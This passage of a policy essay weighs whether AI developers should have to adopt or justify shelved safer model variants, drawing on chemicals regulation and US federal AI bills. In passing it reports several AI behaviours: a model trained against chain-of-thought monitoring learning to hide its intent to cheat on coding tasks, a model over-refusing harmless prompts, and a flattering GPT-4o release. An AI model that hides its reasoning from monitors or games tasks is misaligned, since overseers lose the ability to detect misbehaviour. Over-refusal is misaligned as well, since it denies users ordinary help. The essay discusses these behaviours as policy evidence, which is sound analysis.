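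A feasibility rule avoids that calculation. In a 1981 case about cotton dust in textile mills, the US Supreme Court read "feasible" in workplace safety law as "capable of being done" and held that the regulator didn't have to weigh costs against benefits. On that reading, B is feasible because the developer has already built it, but so is RealSafe-R1, the model that refused 65% of harmless prompts that sounded suspicious. A legislature that didn't want to make developers adopt models like RealSafe-R1 would have to let officials consider usefulness, which would bring back most of the argument about cost.

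### Planning without adoption in Massachusetts

Chemicals law has tried rules at all these levels. The federal Toxics Release Inventory comes closest to a record-only rule, since factories report what they release each year but don't have to look for alternatives. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 goes further by requiring companies that use large amounts of listed chemicals to prepare a plan every two years. The plan identifies ways to use less, such as a different solvent, and assesses whether each is technically possible and what it would cost or save. A state-licensed planner certifies the plan. The company keeps the full version, sends the state a summary, and doesn't have to adopt any of the options.

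Many companies adopted some of the alternatives anyway. According to the state's figures, companies that reported throughout the period from 1990 to 2005 cut their use of toxic chemicals by about 40% and their releases by about 90%, after adjusting for changes in production. An evaluation of the programme's first years put the companies' costs at about $77 million and savings at about $91 million, not counting health benefits.

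Not all of that decline was real, and the law didn't cause all of it. Companies report only if they use more of a chemical than a set threshold, so a factory that drops below the threshold seems to have cut its releases to zero. Bennear (2008) estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* that this could explain up to 40% of the reported fall in Massachusetts. Factories in states without such laws were also releasing less. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Bennear compared factories across the country and found that those in the 14 states with planning laws reduced their releases by about 30% more than they otherwise would have. The laws' effect lasted about six years, perhaps because companies had by then made the cheap improvements.

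The evidence supports a duty to explain, but mainly for alternatives that a company would want once it had examined them properly. A factory that uses less solvent saves money on solvent, but a developer that releases B gets more complaints about refusals. Nothing in the Massachusetts results suggests that writing a plan would lead the developer to accept those complaints. Planning could still help with inexpensive options that nobody has tried, such as adding harmless examples to B's training data.

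### Permission to use a dangerous chemical in Europe

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, comes closer to an adoption duty. Once a chemical is on its authorisation list, companies can't use it after a set date without permission. If a company can't show that it adequately controls the risk, it must show that the benefits of using the chemical outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. A suitable alternative must be safer overall and both technically and economically feasible. Two committees of the European Chemicals Agency assess each application, and the European Commission decides.

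The burden of proof matters here, as it does under California's *Barker* test. In 2016 the Commission allowed a company to keep selling lead chromate pigments, which are used in some yellow and red paints. Sweden sued, arguing that safer pigments were on the market. The EU's General Court annulled the permission in 2019 because the Commission had granted it while uncertain whether alternatives existed, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in 2021. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that had never tested an obvious alternative couldn't defend itself by pointing to the lack of evidence.

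The General Court also described a case where an alternative is suitable in general but the applicant can't switch to it yet. The applicant can then get permission by submitting a substitution plan with a timetable. An AI regulator could similarly let the developer release A for a month while working on B's refusals.

The European Chemicals Agency estimated that the amount of listed chemicals on the EU market fell by about 45% between 2010 and 2021. The fall has several possible causes. Some companies switched to alternatives before they had to apply for permission, as the law intended. Others may have moved production abroad, because the permission rule doesn't cover imported goods made with those chemicals. Industrial output and other EU rules also changed during this period.

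The process is also slow and expensive. In 2025 the agency proposed replacing individual permissions with common limits because so many companies had applied to use chromium compounds. The agency has rarely refused an application outright, so the system's main effect probably comes from the cost and uncertainty of applying. An AI regulator with a similar process would receive applications far more often, since developers update their models many times a year.

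### Safer technology at refineries and chemical plants

In the United States, the EPA has repeatedly reversed its position on requiring plants to consider safer technology. A January 2017 rule required some plants to assess it. The agency repealed that requirement in 2019, arguing partly that accident records from Massachusetts and New Jersey, which had comparable state rules, showed no clear improvement. Serious accidents are rare enough that a real improvement in one or two states would be hard to detect, so the records were weak evidence that the state rules had failed.

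In March 2024 the EPA brought back the assessments for refineries and chemical plants. Higher-risk plants, including any that had recently had an accident, would also have to adopt at least one physical safeguard that works without an operator, such as a containment wall, or something equivalent. The rule gave plants until 10 May 2027 to comply, but in March 2025 the EPA announced that it would reconsider the rule. The rule has therefore produced no results to measure, and plants may never have to meet its main requirements.

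Richmond, California, has had a stricter local rule for longer. The rule required the city's Chevron refinery to adopt inherently safer systems "to the greatest extent feasible". In August 2012 a corroded pipe at the refinery ruptured and the leak caught fire, and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, found that Chevron's specialists had repeatedly recommended inspecting every section of such pipes or replacing them with a steel that resists corrosion better. Chevron had made the first judgement of what was feasible, and the inspectors who reviewed its plans had not required it to replace the pipe. An adoption duty therefore has to give inspectors access to what the company's own engineers have proposed.

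### Objections to a duty to adopt

Regulators may choose badly. They have fewer experts than the developers, and they see a model for weeks, while its developer has worked on it for months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out about an earlier federal framework that a requirement to pass government tests before release is effective only to the extent that the testing agency can keep up with the work. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects disputed judgements whenever a government blocks a model, because the science of measuring risk is still poor. He would still give the government this power, because he thinks that is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

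A duty limited to alternatives the developer set aside requires less of a regulator than most safety rules do. The regulator can compare two models the developer has already tested, instead of designing one or guessing what is possible. If the regulator prefers the set-aside model, the developer can still propose a version that is about as safe and refuses less. But the regulator still has to judge how much the set-aside model's extra refusals matter to users, and the developer probably knows more about that.

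A measured gain can also hide a worse risk. In the 1990s, makers of brake cleaner for car mechanics replaced chlorinated solvents with mixtures containing hexane. The new mixtures were better by the measure the makers were trying to satisfy, but hexane can damage nerves, and some Californian mechanics lost feeling in their hands and feet. Similarly, an AI variant that scores well on fraud tests could be worse in a way nobody tested.

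Under the AI LEAD Act, the Senate bill that copies the reasonable alternative design test, a court might declare a training technique a reasonable alternative because it improves users' safety, even though it does damage elsewhere. For example, many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that reasoning for signs of deception. If the developer also penalises suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to leave out the suspicious part and misbehave anyway. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) reports this in an OpenAI model that learned to hide its intention to cheat on coding tasks. A jury that compared only harmful outputs might choose the model trained with the penalty, even though its reasoning now reveals little about its intentions. People who think AI systems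 may have welfare add that a technique could be terrible for the model while making users slightly safer, and product liability law gives a court no obvious way to consider that harm.

The bill allows a defence, because the injured person must also prove that the alternative was reasonable. The developer could present evidence that the technique weakens monitoring. That evidence will be hard to produce later, so the log entry for a variant should state whether its training used the same signals that the developer relies on to catch misbehaviour. A regulator could also exclude such techniques from the duty. Where there is only ordinary uncertainty about B, the regulator could let the developer release it to a small share of users first and return to A if B caused new problems.

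Rivals may not be bound by the same duty. Suppose a developer replaces A with B, and some of the people who make harmful requests move to a competitor whose model gives harmful replies to 2% of them. In the retest, A gave harmful replies to 1.15% and B to 0.5%. If a share s of these people leave, the average rate is

(1 − s) × 0.5% + s × 2%

This is higher than A's 1.15% once s exceeds about 43%. Fraudsters are more likely to leave than ordinary users, because they are looking for a model that will help them, so the objection is stronger for deliberate misuse than for flattery. A person whose chatbot stops endorsing their delusions might also leave, though many would not. The obvious reply is to apply the duty to every developer that sells in the same market, wherever it is based, but a duty on sellers would hardly cover models that anyone can download and run.

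Developers may also respond by keeping an approved model for too long, or by avoiding variants that a regulator might force them to use, for the same reasons that liability can discourage a search for safer alternatives. If every change needed approval, even a good correction could be delayed. OpenAI took around 24 hours to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o, and an agency would have had to approve the replacement within that time to avoid slowing the withdrawal. An adoption duty should therefore apply to planned releases and exempt emergency returns to an earlier version. The required choice also shouldn't be permanent. Permissions under REACH have a review date, and a decision in favour of B could lapse when the developer trained its next model.

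These replies work best when B has no serious drawback and the harm is grave. They are weaker when B is safer but noticeably less useful, because the official then has to decide what users should put up with. The case for a duty to explain is strongest in that situation, although the Massachusetts results give little reason to expect developers to change their minds.

### What developers have accepted voluntarily

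Developers already hold back some models without a legal duty to do so. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, and it later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic went further on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several costly decisions at once.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that someone would need to steal to copy it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, improved. Anthropic had found that these classifiers were "not yet at the standard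 that we believe more capable models require", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It had separately limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

The pause on releases is the closest of these to an adoption duty. Anthropic gave up revenue because a safeguard wasn't good enough. Its stock market debut less than two weeks earlier had raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Anthropic chose the standard for the safeguard and will decide when it has been met. A stricter filter threshold might have met that standard sooner while blocking more harmless requests. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic considered that option unless it chooses to share its records.

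The same difficulty applies to the training delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and be moving its computers to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would expose a fake pause. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, what it calls "employee-like access", and they could settle such questions if their agreements let them publish the answer.

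The six-week delay may also have little effect. Lifland reported that in his group's model it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. The group expected a larger effect from a different experiment, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. If the company kept doing this throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimated would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

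These estimates are very uncertain, and they measure only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day. The forecast does show that "we delayed" is a poor description of a safeguard. A useful record would include what the company improved during the delay and how it measured the improvement.

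In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks voluntary steps can also influence competitors, through a process the essay calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits tell Anthropic's rivals that they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, the rivals become more interested in that practice. Amodei says this happens "almost without fail" once a few recruits have done it. This is an executive's account of the company's own influence, and Amodei doesn't consider the process sufficient, also calling for laws that would let the government block a model that presents an unacceptable risk.

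### Three federal proposals

Congress had three serious proposals of this kind before it by early December 2026. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
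| Who tests the model | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who could block a release | The government, if the model is dangerous | The government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Who could demand a safeguard | Nobody through federal standards, because the bill sets no binding ones | Probably the regulator, as a condition of approval | The government, through binding safety standards |
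| Status on 4 December 2026 | Revised bill, not law | Bill announced on 3 December, not law | Discussion draft, not law |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the original FRONTIER bill on 23 July, with Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation noted that this version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Trahan's revision drops that provision. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Hashim and colleagues report that the two are still talking.

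MONITOR would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The approval process would be a good time for the regulator to ask for the list of set-aside alternatives, because the developer needs its approval. Requiring approval also carries the greatest risk of slowing corrections to a model already in use.

SAFE AI would give the government the most detailed control. Evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, so they could see a variant like B while the developer was still choosing. The federal testing centre, CAISI, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. That would cover an agent that broke into a stranger's computer, but perhaps not variant A, which gives fraudsters the instructions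 they ask for. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that violations would bring civil penalties.

The powers Hashim and colleagues describe all depend on how dangerous a model is, not on whether its developer had a safer one. If the regulator judged A's risk acceptable, the developer could release A without explaining why it had shelved B. A duty to adopt shelved alternatives would need an extra clause requiring the regulator to compare the two models. A duty to explain would need a smaller change, since the developer could attach its list of alternatives to the risk assessment.

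The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any unfinished bill would then have to be introduced again. Most of SAFE AI's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model almost at once. If the act became law on 1 March 2027, developers would not have to meet most of its requirements until September 2028.
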